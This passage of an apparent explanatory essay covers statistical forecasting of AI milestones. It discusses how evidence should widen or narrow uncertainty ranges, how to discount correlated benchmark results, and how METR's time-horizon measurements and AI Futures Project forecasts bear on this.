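The variance still falls on average. Suppose a test gives a "fast" reading 90% of the time if the faster model is right and 10% of the time if the slower one is. If the faster model starts with a weight of 10%, the chance of a fast reading is 18%. That reading would bring the weights to 50/50 and leave the forecaster much less certain. Without it, the weight on the faster model would fall to about 1% and the variance to 1.11. Weighted by probability, the variance after the test averages 1.49, well below the 1.81 before it.

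New evidence can widen a range by shifting belief from a narrow model to a broad one. In a comment on Cook's post, Jonathan Rougier describes someone who is 99% sure that a quantity comes from a narrow distribution with a high mean and gives a 1% chance to a broad distribution with a low mean. The variance starts small. If the observed value is low, the broad distribution becomes the more likely of the two, and the variance rises even if hardly any doubt remains about which distribution is right.

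#### Exponential or faster?

Exponential and faster-than-exponential trends in time horizons are hard to tell apart for a long time. Suppose both start with a doubling time of 4 months. The exponential trend keeps doubling every 4 months, while each doubling in the faster trend takes 10% less time than the last.

| Months from now | Doublings, exponential | Doublings, faster model |
|---|---|---|
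| 12 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 18 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| 25 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| 40 | 10 | no limit |

If a measurement of the horizon has a standard deviation of half a doubling, a reading exactly on the faster curve after 12 months is only 1.3 times as likely under the faster model as under the slower one, so it should raise a 10% weight on the faster model to 13%. After 18 months, such a reading is about 16 times as likely and should raise the weight from 10% to 64%. Both figures overstate the strength of the evidence because they treat the initial doubling time as known. A constant doubling time of three and a half months would also produce 3.4 doublings in a year.

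The last row of the table depends on the particular curve. If every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many of them fit into 40 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls growth that reaches infinity in a finite time singular, and stresses that growth can be faster than exponential without being singular, since doubling times may shrink too slowly or stop shrinking at some minimum. For AI systems that help to build better ones, the paper argues that growth is singular only if the time taken by each round of improvement approaches zero quickly enough. If the measured values are near the border between singular and non-singular growth, data will hardly show which side they are on. A forecaster then has to give both some probability, and the upper end of a long-range forecast depends heavily on probabilities that the data can't settle.

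People also disagree about whether the faster model is right in principle. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for the scenario *AI 2027*, defended faster-than-exponential growth of time horizons in an exchange with readers of its blog. It argued that if an AI system eventually outperforms humans on tasks of every length, its horizon is infinite, which an exponential trend never reaches. One reader, a physicist, replied that an AI system doesn't need an infinite horizon to be superhuman. A software engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software does ten years of it, so an AI system with a reliable ten-year horizon would already exceed any single human.

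The forecasters answered with a simple model in which AI systems start out ahead of people on short tasks, but people gain more from each extra hour. The horizon is the point at which people catch up. If AI systems come to gain as much per hour as people do, people never catch up, so the horizon becomes infinite even though the systems remain finite. The physicist objected that performance flattens out with time, for people as well as machines. The forecasters agreed but thought their conclusion still held. They also accepted that it is reasonable to combine an exponential trend with a lower horizon requirement for automating software work, which their model allows.

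Forecasters can therefore still give substantial weight to both models. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that under the faster one, time horizons could go to infinity without other measures of intelligence doing the same. So evidence for the faster trend should widen a forecast of the time horizon more than a forecast of, say, scientific output.

#### The rival has to be in the forecast

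A forecast can go wrong when it gives the alternative trend too little weight. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested language models' forecasts of 50 simulated epidemics. The models saw 60 steps of rising, unlabelled case numbers and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. In each simulation, public-health measures later made cases peak and decline. The more capable models gave worse forecasts because they recognised the exponential growth and extended it more aggressively. The upper tail of their distributions rose with the trend, while the lower tail stayed where it was. The problem did not arise in a control with linear growth and the same kind of downward break.

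Extending a range upwards in this way widens it without covering the values that would result if the trend changed. A forecaster who widens a range because the trend may change should extend it to include those values.

### When the forecast is a date computed from a growth rate

A range of dates can widen even when the forecaster is no less sure of the inputs. Suppose a milestone requires a time horizon eight doublings longer than today's, for example 256 hours instead of one. With a doubling time of 3 to 6 months, the milestone is 24 to 48 months away, a range of 24 months. If new results suggest slower progress and the forecaster raises the estimated doubling time to 4 to 8 months, the milestone is 32 to 64 months away, a range of 32 months, which is a third wider than before.

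In both cases the late end is twice as far off as the early end, so the forecaster's relative uncertainty hasn't changed. A forecaster who kept the range 24 months wide around the new centre would be claiming to know more than before, because the doubling time would have to lie between about 4.4 and 7.4 months, a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.

The passage of time tends to narrow a range, because fewer doublings remain. If a year of slow progress produces two of the eight doublings, the remaining six will take 24 to 48 months from the new date, at 4 to 8 months each. The published range then moves a year later but keeps its width, because the progress already made offsets the worse growth estimate.

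Uncertainty about how many doublings remain compounds uncertainty about how long each will take. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the time horizon needed for an automated coder, a system that could take over the coding at an AI company, at 125 years of human work. The physicist in the exchange thought that one month at 80% reliability might be enough. These estimates are about 10.6 doublings apart, which amounts to three and a half years if each doubling takes 4 months and seven years if each takes 8. When growth is slower, any uncertainty about the milestone therefore adds more years to the range.

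#### Would a year of data help?

Around New Year 2026, a reader asked the AI Futures forecasters whether they should expect to be less uncertain about the date of the automated coder once they had the data for 2026. One of them answered that their uncertainty should fall in expectation, "or else we're messing something up", but that it could easily rise. If timelines seemed to be getting shorter or staying about the same, the forecasters would probably be slightly more confident, but if timelines seemed to be getting longer, they might be less confident, because the uncertainty would spread over more years at the late end. The forecaster expected this spread because the distribution already has a long right tail, and because the supply of computing power and human labour grows more slowly further into the future, so each remaining step takes more calendar time.

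Both parts of the answer are correct, and the eight-doublings example shows how both can be true. The range of 24 to 48 months can be treated as an 80% range for a distribution that is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, so that uncertainty is proportional to the wait. Suppose the forecaster expects the next piece of news to move the centre by about 5% in either direction, which is a fifth of a standard deviation on that scale. The proportional width should then shrink by 2% whatever the news is. If the news is good, the range narrows from 24 months wide to 22.3, because both the wait and the proportional uncertainty have fallen. If it is bad, the range widens to 24.8 months, because the longer wait outweighs the fall in proportional uncertainty. The average of the two widths is 23.5 months, slightly less than the original 24.

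A comment on Cook's post gives the general result that a small piece of news raises uncertainty when it points towards the forecast's longer tail and lowers it when it points towards the shorter one. Most forecasts of AI milestones have their longer tail on the late side, so news that points to a later date tends to widen them.

Raising the estimated doubling time from 3–6 months to 4–8 months lengthens the forecast wait by a third. A forecaster who considered news of that size typical should have started with a much wider range than 24 to 48 months, and the news should then have reduced the range's proportional width. Keeping that width fixed after such a large change is reasonable only if the forecaster had expected minor news, or if the news also gave new grounds for doubt, such as a reason to think the doubling time is unstable.

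### When the milestone has not arrived

Each year that passes without a milestone is also evidence. In the earlier example of a milestone with a 10% chance every year, the range moved later without changing width only because the forecaster was certain of the yearly chance. A forecaster who is unsure of that chance should take a year without the milestone as a sign that it is lower than expected, and a lower chance makes the wait longer and harder to predict.

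A simple curve for this case gives the probability that the milestone has still not arrived after t years as

b / (b + t)

With b at 10 years, the median wait is 10 years, since 10/(10 + 10) is one half. The chance of arrival starts at 10% a year. After five years without the milestone, the remaining wait follows the same curve with b at 15, or 15/(15 + t), so the median remaining wait is 15 years and the yearly chance has dropped to 6.7%.

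| | At the start | After five years without arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance | 10% | 6.7% |
| Median remaining wait | 10 years | 15 years |
| 50% range for the remaining wait | 3.3 to 30 years | 5 to 45 years |
| Width of that range | 26.7 years | 40 years |

The median date has moved from year 10 to year 20. Each year that passed without the milestone being reached moved the median two years later, one year to account for the time that had passed and one because the delay showed that the milestone is harder than it looked.

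The curve comes from a forecaster who thinks the chance is constant but doesn't know how large it is. *BDA3 Chapter 2 Exercise 20*, a problem from a Bayesian statistics textbook with a worked solution, has the same structure. The wait is exponential, the rate has a gamma distribution (a standard choice for an unknown positive quantity), and the only observation is that the wait exceeds 100. With the gamma distribution that gives the curve above, the standard deviation of the rate is 1/b, so it falls from 0.10 a year to 0.067 after five years. The forecaster is then less certain of the date even though they are more certain of the rate, because small differences between low rates make large differences to the wait.

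This is the hardest case to reconcile with the rule that variance falls on average. The rule doesn't apply to the wait itself, because the curve's tail is so long that the variance is infinite both before and after. The width of the 50% range doesn't fall on average either. There is a one-third chance that the milestone arrives within the five years and the width drops to zero, and a two-thirds chance that it doesn't arrive and the width rises to 40 years, so the average stays at the original 26.7 years.

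The rule does hold for any yes-or-no question about the milestone. The chance of arrival within 30 years of the start is 75%, with an uncertainty of 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.188. Five years without arrival lower the chance to 62.5% and raise the uncertainty to 0.234, while arrival within those five years would have reduced the uncertainty to zero. The average uncertainty, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.156. It is lower than the original 0.188 by the expected squared change in the probability.

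#### Davidson's version for AGI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, forecasts AGI with this kind of reasoning. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. He then asks what that person should believe. Each year counts as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. The forecaster chooses the initial estimate of that chance and the number of "virtual successes", which sets how much weight the initial estimate has against later failures.

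With one virtual success, the probability that AGI first arrives in year n is approximately

β / (β + n)²

where β is the median wait. This is the rate at which the curve b/(b + t) falls, with β in place of b. Davidson's central estimate for the first trial is 1 in 300, which makes the median wait 299 years at the start. After 64 years of failure it is 363 years, every range for the remaining wait is about a fifth wider, and the chance of AGI by 2036 comes to about 4%. His overall figure is 8%, mainly because he also considers models in which trials are increases in research effort or computing power, both of which were growing fast.

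The fewer virtual successes a forecaster assumes, the more the range widens after failed trials. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) takes a first-trial chance of 1 in 100 and supposes that 100 trials fail. The chance then falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten. Ranges for the remaining wait would roughly double with one virtual success and grow by about a tenth with ten. As the number of virtual successes goes to infinity, the forecaster becomes certain of the yearly chance, and the range moves later without widening. Davidson rejects that extreme, arguing that an annual chance of 1 in 300 may be a reasonable starting point but that nobody should still believe it after 10,000 years of failed effort. He prefers between half a virtual success and one.

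The fact that AGI has not yet arrived also changes the weights on rival models. Davidson compares this to a red button that makes a sound either 80% of the time or 1% of the time. One silent press is good evidence for the 1% rate. One of his calculations starts with equal weight on two models, one that measures trials in calendar years and one that measures them in computing power, with inputs that make the second far more optimistic. Because AGI had not been built by 2020, the optimistic model's weight falls from 50% to 23%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 8.3% instead of the 13% that fixed weights would give.

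#### When waiting should narrow the range

The widening depends on the yearly chance going down. If the forecaster had thought that the milestone was certain to come within 20 years and equally likely to come at any time in that period, five years without it would leave 15 years and shrink the 50% range from 10 years to 7.5. The yearly chance would rise because the same probability has to fit into less time. Davidson points out that such a forecast makes sense only for someone who knows an end point. He also examined models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In those models, the chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines, so a forecaster using one might properly narrow the range for some years and widen it afterwards.

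Which case applies to AI depends on what else the forecaster has seen. Davidson's isolated observer knows nothing about how capable AI systems are, which Davidson lists as a weakness of his framework. A forecaster who has watched time horizons double several times in a year without reaching the milestone also knows that less progress is still needed, so the yearly chance of reaching it may well have gone up. Non-arrival justifies a wider range for that forecaster only if the milestone failed to arrive at the level of measured progress where it was expected, for instance if systems passed the expected time horizon and still could not do the job.

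How often a range widens is therefore a poor guide to whether the forecaster is making a mistake. On the curve with b at 10 years, there is a 91% chance that the first year passes without the milestone, in which case the range should widen by a tenth. There is a 50% chance that the forecaster should widen it every year for ten years. In the example with unknown noise, only one result in five should raise the variance. A forecaster who repeatedly widens a range and attributes this to the noisiness of the latest models needs to explain better why the earlier ranges allowed for so little noise.

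## How much does evidence count when it is not independent?

Developers usually release a new AI model with scores on many benchmarks, and several groups soon publish their own assessments of what it can do. These results are often wrong in the same direction, so a forecaster who treats each as independent evidence will narrow the range too far. To correct for this, the forecaster can use the effective number of observations, which is the number of independent results that would carry as much information as the correlated ones.

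### Five results that count as little more than one

Suppose n results all estimate the same quantity. Each has an error of variance v, and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the summed errors contains n terms of v and n(n − 1) terms of rv. Dividing by n² gives

variance of the average error = v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Independent results would give v/n, so the average is as accurate as the average of this many independent results:

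effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Results | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

The last row, 1/r, is a ceiling because each error has a part that all the results share, with variance rv, and a part of its own. Averaging cancels the separate parts but does not reduce the shared part.

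Research on combining experts' opinions developed this idea. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, built a model that merges several distributions into one and accounts for dependence between their sources. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on their combined precision "tend to be remarkably low". Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, describes *m* dependent experts as equivalent to *k* independent ones, where *k* is at most *m* and sometimes can be bounded but not calculated exactly.

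In the earlier time-horizon example, the forecast was centred on 4 hours with a variance of 1, measured in doublings. Suppose that five evaluations arrive instead of one. They average 16 hours, each has an error variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, so together they count as 1.19 independent results. The new precision is 1 + 1.19 = 2.19, which gives a standard deviation of 0.68 doublings. A forecaster who treats the five as independent gets a precision of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.41 doublings, so the revised range is too narrow.

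| How the forecaster treats the five results | New centre | "80%" range | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| As 1.19 results | 8.5 hours | 4.7 to 15.5 hours | 80% |
| As five independent results | 12.7 hours | 8.8 to 18.2 hours | 50% |
| As a single result | 8 hours | 4.3 to 15 hours | 82% |
| As 1.19 results, but keeping the old width | 8.5 hours | 3.5 to 20.6 hours | 94% |

Double counting makes the range too narrow. It also moves the centre too far, because the forecaster gives the new results a weight of five sixths instead of a little over half. With the correct centre, the narrow range would still have covered 56% of outcomes. Keeping the old width, by contrast, leaves the range too wide.

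Double counting also shows up in the record of revisions. The double-counting forecaster's expected squared movement is 1.28. By Augenblick and Rabin's theorem, a Bayesian's expected squared movement cannot exceed the initial variance, which was 1 here.

Forecasters rarely know r, but a rough estimate is enough. If the true correlation were 0.5, the correct standard deviation would be 0.61 instead of 0.68, and both are far from the 0.41 obtained by assuming independence. As the table shows, counting a highly correlated batch as a single result loses almost no accuracy.

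### Where AI evidence shares its errors

Evidence is most clearly not independent when several organisations use the same data. Epoch AI republishes METR's time horizons, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecasts them, and the AI Futures Project has used them as an input to its model. If METR's tasks are misleading, all three will inherit the error. Suppose that METR's measurement error accounts for 90% of the variance in each organisation's reading, and that the rest comes from independent errors in each organisation's own analysis. Together, the three readings then count as about 1.07 independent results.

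Successive models from one laboratory are less tightly linked. A laboratory that tunes one model towards benchmark-like tasks will probably do the same with the next, but its methods change over time. If errors have a correlation of 0.8 between one model and the next, 0.64 between models two releases apart, and so on, the first model counts as one result and each later one counts as a ninth of a result. Twenty models then count as about three results. This count can grow without limit as models are added, because the shared error eventually fades.

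The same correlation makes the change between two models easier to measure. If both measurements have an error variance of 1 and the errors are independent, the difference has an error variance of 2. With a correlation of 0.8, it is only 0.4, because most of the error cancels. A test that doubles every model's apparent time horizon would mislead a forecaster about how capable the models are, but not about how fast their horizons are doubling. Forecasters should therefore weigh a batch of results separately as evidence about the current level and about the growth rate.

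Forecasters also read each other's forecasts. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information. In the simplest case, we can correct for this by counting each underlying source once. If one forecaster relies on evaluations A and B and another on A and C, they have three evaluations between them, not four. The overlap is harder to see when a forecaster has moved towards a colleague's view without saying how far.

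Publicity for record results causes a different problem, because records tend to be overestimates. If five equally capable models have independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the five results will on average be 1.16 too high. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder tends to be someone who overvalued the item. *Competitive Bidding with Dependent Value Estimates* analyses how the curse changes when the bidders' errors are dependent. In the five-model example, correlation reduces it. With a correlation of 0.8 between each pair of errors, the highest result is on average only 0.52 too high, because an error shared equally by all the models doesn't affect which one ranks first. Someone who hears only about the record can't correct for this without knowing how many results it was chosen from. A forecast of the highest published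 score needs no correction, because luck counts towards that outcome.

### What correlations between benchmarks measure

*BenchScope (2026)* measured how far scores overlap across the six benchmarks of a public leaderboard for open models, using results from 4,576 language models. The scores had an effective dimension of 1.66, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary. The models ranked almost identically on BBH and MMLU-Pro, with a rank correlation of 0.96, and dropping MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimension by less than 0.02. IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions, added the most independent information.

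Other collections also have fewer dimensions than tests. *Submodular Benchmark Selection (2026)* used principal components, which are weighted combinations of scores chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible:

| Scores | Number of tests | Components that explain 90% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5,452 language models on the subjects of MMLU, a knowledge test | 57 | 2 |
| 263 text-embedding models on a standard suite of tasks | 56 | 6 |
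| 118 models on benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards | 114 | 8 |

The paper proposes running a new model on a few well-chosen benchmarks and predicting the rest of its scores. A forecaster who knows a model's scores on the first few MMLU subjects therefore learns little from the fiftieth. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy (2026)* tried to predict scores on each of 12 benchmarks from the other 11 and found that some were far more redundant than others. It warns that an average score gives too much weight to abilities that several benchmarks measure.

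The r in the formula is the correlation between *errors*, however, so BenchScope's 0.96 can't be used for it. These studies measure the correlation between *scores*, which also move together because some models are better than others. Suppose ability varies across models with a variance of 9, and two benchmarks measure it with independent errors, each with a variance of 1. Their scores will have a correlation of 0.9, but because their errors are independent, they still count as two full results about any one model's ability.

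The right r depends on what the forecaster wants to know. The benchmarks' errors may be nearly independent when the forecaster wants to know how well a model does on tests of this kind, so each new test helps. But when the question is whether the model can replace a programmer, all the benchmarks share a source of error, which is the gap between doing well on tests and doing the job. If that gap accounts for 80% of each benchmark's error variance, r is 0.8, and the benchmarks together can't count as more than 1.25 independent results, however many are added. A workplace trial that didn't share the gap would be worth more than another ten tests, even if it were noisier than any one of them.

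The correlations also depend on which models are compared. Scores on BBH and MMLU-Pro had a correlation of 0.88 among models with at least 30 billion parameters, compared with 0.96 across the whole collection. Forecasts of AI progress usually concern the few leading models, which vary much less than thousands of open models of all sizes do.

### Do people correct for shared sources?

Even when people know exactly how their sources overlap, many fail to allow for it. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested this in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* with 234 participants, mostly students, at the University of Bonn. Participants estimated the number of items in an imaginary container ten times and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent, unbiased estimate.

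One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and three messages from intermediaries, each the average of A's estimate and one of the other three. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows A's estimate and the average of A's and B's can work out B's. The instructions explained all this, and participants had to answer control questions correctly before they could start.

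In one task, the first group saw four estimates, 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw A's estimate of 12 and messages from three intermediaries, 10.5, 11 and 6, each the average of A's estimate and the intermediary's own. Adding the three messages, subtracting A's estimate and halving the result gives the correct answer, 7.75. Averaging all four numbers gives 9.88, because A's estimate is included in each of them. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

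The two groups' answers differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks, always in the direction expected from double counting. Double counting cost participants about €2.70, almost half of what they typically earned for accuracy. Tripling the rewards made people spend longer on the tasks but didn't reduce the bias.

Enke and Zimmermann also scored each participant from 0, for full correction, to 1, for simply averaging the messages. The median was 0.68 in the main version with overlapping messages and 0.05 in the version without overlap. Most people scored close to 0 or 1. The appendix reports lower medians, 0.39 and 0.24, for two other versions with overlapping messages, so the size of the effect is less certain than its existence.

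The bias nearly disappeared with only two computers and one intermediary. It partly returned, with a median of 0.25, when three intermediaries reported on the same two computers, although the arithmetic was no harder. When participants worked with both kinds of message, most answered correctly. People could do the arithmetic but often didn't notice that they needed to. That is encouraging for forecasters, who can list the original measurements behind the reports they have read before deciding how much has changed. Their task is harder in another way, though, because they aren't given a diagram of who copied from whom.

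Participants gave only a best estimate, so we don't know how narrow their ranges would have been. But if the computers' errors are roughly normal, averaging the four messages is only as accurate as averaging 2.3 independent estimates, so someone who treated the four as independent would state an 80% range that covered about 67% of outcomes.

Experience may not correct double counting either. In the example, the true number was 10, so people who double counted came closer than those who reasoned correctly. Double counting makes estimates swing too much but doesn't push them up or down on average, and a few outcomes are not enough to reveal it.

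### Three methods with one answer

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines were slightly shorter and that it was somewhat more confident in them. It had previously forecast the automated coder from time horizons alone, and now added two other ways to estimate how much AI progress the milestone requires.

| Method | What it extrapolates | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | The length of coding tasks that AI can complete | METR's measurements |
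| Coding uplift | How much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies | Anthropic staff surveys, a METR study, other researchers' estimates |
| Revenue | The leading AI developer's annual revenue | Past revenue compared with the Epoch Capabilities Index |

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, was struck that all three gave "basically the same answer, independently". He explained that he had guessed the parameters without working out the dates in his head, and the team had then calculated the results. He took the agreement as some reason for more confidence and made his final forecast slightly more confident than the model's.

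His procedure guards against choosing parameters to produce a desired date, but it doesn't make the methods' errors independent. All three use the same model, so they share its assumptions about future computing power, research labour and how much AI will speed up AI research. If computing power grows more slowly than the model assumes, all three dates will be too early. Eli Lifland lengthened his own forecast partly to allow for unknown limitations and mistakes in the model, which could affect every method.

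The evidence overlaps too. METR supplied both the time horizons and the study that Kokotajlo used as a rough lower bound on present uplift. Anthropic's staff surveys inform the uplift estimate, and its revenue informs the revenue estimate. A surge at Anthropic, for whatever reason, could therefore bring forward two of the dates.

The same few people also made the judgement calls. Kokotajlo estimated coding uplift at 2 times today and 20 times for an automated coder. In a simplified version of the method, uplift minus one grows exponentially, so it must double about 4.2 times to rise from 1 to 19. The staff surveys, after a correction, suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which moves the automated coder from 15 months away to 21. Anthropic's revenue had been growing 10 times a year, but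 the forecasters assumed growth of 5 to 7 times a year because they expected a slowdown. Both adjustments may be sensible, but they reflect the same people's sense of how fast AI is moving.

The forecasters acknowledged that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose parameters, although they had tried not to look at the results first. But Lifland had seen the results of the simplified uplift model before setting his uplift parameters. The forecasters also suspected that Anthropic's employees overestimate how much AI helps them, and noted that revenue depends on many things besides capability.

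How much confidence three agreeing methods should add depends on how correlated their errors are. If the errors were independent, averaging the three estimates would reduce the standard deviation to 58% of a single method's. With a correlation of 0.5 it would fall to 82%, and with 0.8 only to 93%. Kokotajlo's slight adjustment fits the higher correlations well, so the word "independently" is a bigger problem than the adjustment.

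Agreement between forecasting methods is weak evidence of accuracy when the methods share errors, because shared errors move their dates in the same direction. If three methods have independent errors, their earliest and latest dates will differ on average by 1.7 standard deviations of one method's error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average gap will be less than half that. Three close dates could therefore all be accurate or all be wrong in the same way, and the dates alone aren't enough to tell which.

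Kokotajlo then described another "interesting convergence". The group graded its *AI 2027* scenario and found that progress had run at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. If both dates count as agreement, this is a loose check. It also reuses evidence, since coding uplift is one of the quantities graded. Kokotajlo moved his forecast only one month earlier because of this convergence.

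Brendan Halstead, the update's third forecaster, adjusted in the opposite direction. With his parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these forecasts were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

### Why mixtures err in the other direction

The AI Futures Project combined its three methods in a weighted mixture, which doesn't narrow the forecast when the methods agree, because a mixture of three identical distributions is the same distribution. Mixing the forecasts means treating them as rival answers rather than as new evidence. This avoids double counting but tends to make ranges too wide.

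Gneiting and Ranjan prove this with the PIT, the probability a forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome. The mixture's PIT is the weighted average of the individual forecasts' PITs. An average of several quantities varies less than the most variable of them, unless they always move together. If each forecast has the ideal PIT variance of 1/12 and the forecasts sometimes differ, the mixture's PIT variance is below 1/12, so the mixture is overdispersed.

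With equal weights, and the same correlation c between any two PITs, the variance is

PIT variance of the mixture = (1/12) × (1 + (n − 1)c) / n

This is 1/12 divided by the effective number from the start of the section, with c in place of r. The more independent the forecasts are, the more a mixture of them overstates the uncertainty.

Suppose an outcome is the sum of three independent quantities, each with variance 1. One forecaster knows the first quantity and another knows the second, so each correctly gives the outcome a variance of 2. An equal mixture of their forecasts has an average variance of 2.5, but the average squared error of its mean is 1.5. The mixture's 80% range covers about 89% of outcomes. Someone who knew both quantities could add them and forecast the outcome with a variance of 1.

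In an example from *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017), one doctor sees only a patient's scan, another sees only a blood test, and each gives a 90% probability that the patient is healthy. Any average of the two is 90%, but someone who had seen both results should be more confident. If half of such patients are healthy and the tests err independently, the right probability is almost 99%. If both doctors had looked at the same scan, 90% would be right. Satopää concludes that averaging works well when forecasters rely on very similar information and otherwise produces underconfident forecasts.

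Statisticians can correct a mixture's spread using its past performance. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, let the correction change over time and applied it to exchange rates and US inflation. Calibration generally improved, and accuracy rose most where the original forecasts were poorly calibrated. But such corrections need a long series of outcomes, which forecasts of AI milestones don't have.

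Without that record, a forecaster might hope that the mixture's extra width will offset double counting. Gneiting and Ranjan note that mixtures often do well in practice because the individual forecasts are too narrow. How well the extra width offsets double counting depends on whether the forecasters made the same mistake.

If two forecasters each double count five results, as in the time-horizon example, their "80%" ranges cover 50% of outcomes. If they saw separate batches of results, with no shared error between the batches, their centres will usually differ, and a mixture of their forecasts will be wider than either one. The mixture's 80% range covers about 80% of outcomes, but only by a coincidence of these numbers, and with more such forecasters the mixture would become too wide. Even with two, it is wider than necessary, because someone who had both batches and counted them properly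 would have a standard deviation of 0.54 doublings, against about 0.68 for the mixture.

If both forecasters saw the same five results, they will publish the same range, and mixing the two ranges will leave coverage at 50%. Forecasters who rely on the same METR data and on each other's opinions are closer to this case, so mixing their forecasts will do little to correct their double counting.

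## How should a noisy, capped or corrected measurement change a range?

During 2026 METR corrected one time-horizon measurement, could give only a lower limit for another, and reported three very different values for a third. These measurements all bear on a forecast that Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, published on the blog Planned Obsolescence on 14 January 2026. She predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported for any AI model by 31 December. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours, her median was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to bound accurately, which she put at probably around 40 hours "in reality".

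Her 60% range of 15 to 40 hours spans 1.4 doublings, with 24 hours near its midpoint on that scale. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, set by Claude Opus 4.5, which came out on 24 November 2025. Reaching 24 hours from there takes 2.3 doublings in 13.2 months, or one every 5.7 months. Reaching 15 hours takes one every 8.1 months, and reaching 40 hours takes one every 4.3 months.

In a follow-up, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra explained that she had started from a rule of thumb of two doublings a year and raised the result slightly. She also worked out what other trends would have given, starting from 5 hours in January:

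| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Rule of thumb | 6 months | 20 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

She concluded that her median, and especially her 80th percentile, should have been higher from the start, given that she had taken the trend since 2024 seriously. She had also counted growth from January instead of from Opus 4.5's release, which left out five weeks. At the 2025 pace, including them would raise 54 hours to 68.

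Around the start of February, traders in Manifold's prediction market *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* gave a 34% chance of a horizon above 24 hours and a 14% chance of one above 40 hours. Cotra's figures were higher, at 50% and 20%.

### How noisy is a time horizon?

METR publishes a 95% interval with each estimate. For Opus 4.5 it originally ran from 1.8 to 21 hours, a width of 3.5 doublings. In January 2026 METR enlarged its task suite, which then had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by only 11%, to 5.3 hours, but its interval narrowed to 2.8 to 12 hours, or 2.1 doublings.

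The gain did not last, because the next model was better. METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was 11 hours 59 minutes. The interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings, most of it above the estimate. The model failed few of the tasks, so the results only weakly constrained the upper end. Cotra considers the wide interval a virtue of the measure, because intervals on an ordinary benchmark narrow as scores approach 100%, just when the test can no longer be used to distinguish good models.

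METR (2026) examined in March how far the estimates depend on its method of analysis. The logistic curve that it fits to each AI system's results is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a human needs, h is the system's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When a system fails a few of them anyway, the fit has to become shallower, which pushes the 50% horizon up. METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The improved record lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9.

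Other reasonable choices also gave lower figures. Fitting alternative curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Using only the private tasks, which models are less likely to have seen in training, lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this excluded five public research tasks on which it had done very well. Anthropic, its developer, told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop merely reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

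The times humans need for the tasks are also uncertain. METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. It reckons that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. The estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. One correction for this noise would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, although METR warns against relying on that figure.

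How much a forecast should allow for this error depends on what is being forecast. Cotra forecasts the number that METR publishes, so a flaw that raises every model's measured horizon equally hardly affects her forecast. A forecast of what AI systems can really do has to allow for the flaw in full.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) likewise found that errors in the human times affect the horizons more than their growth rate. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widened METR's intervals by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

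### Start from the new level and add only the remaining growth

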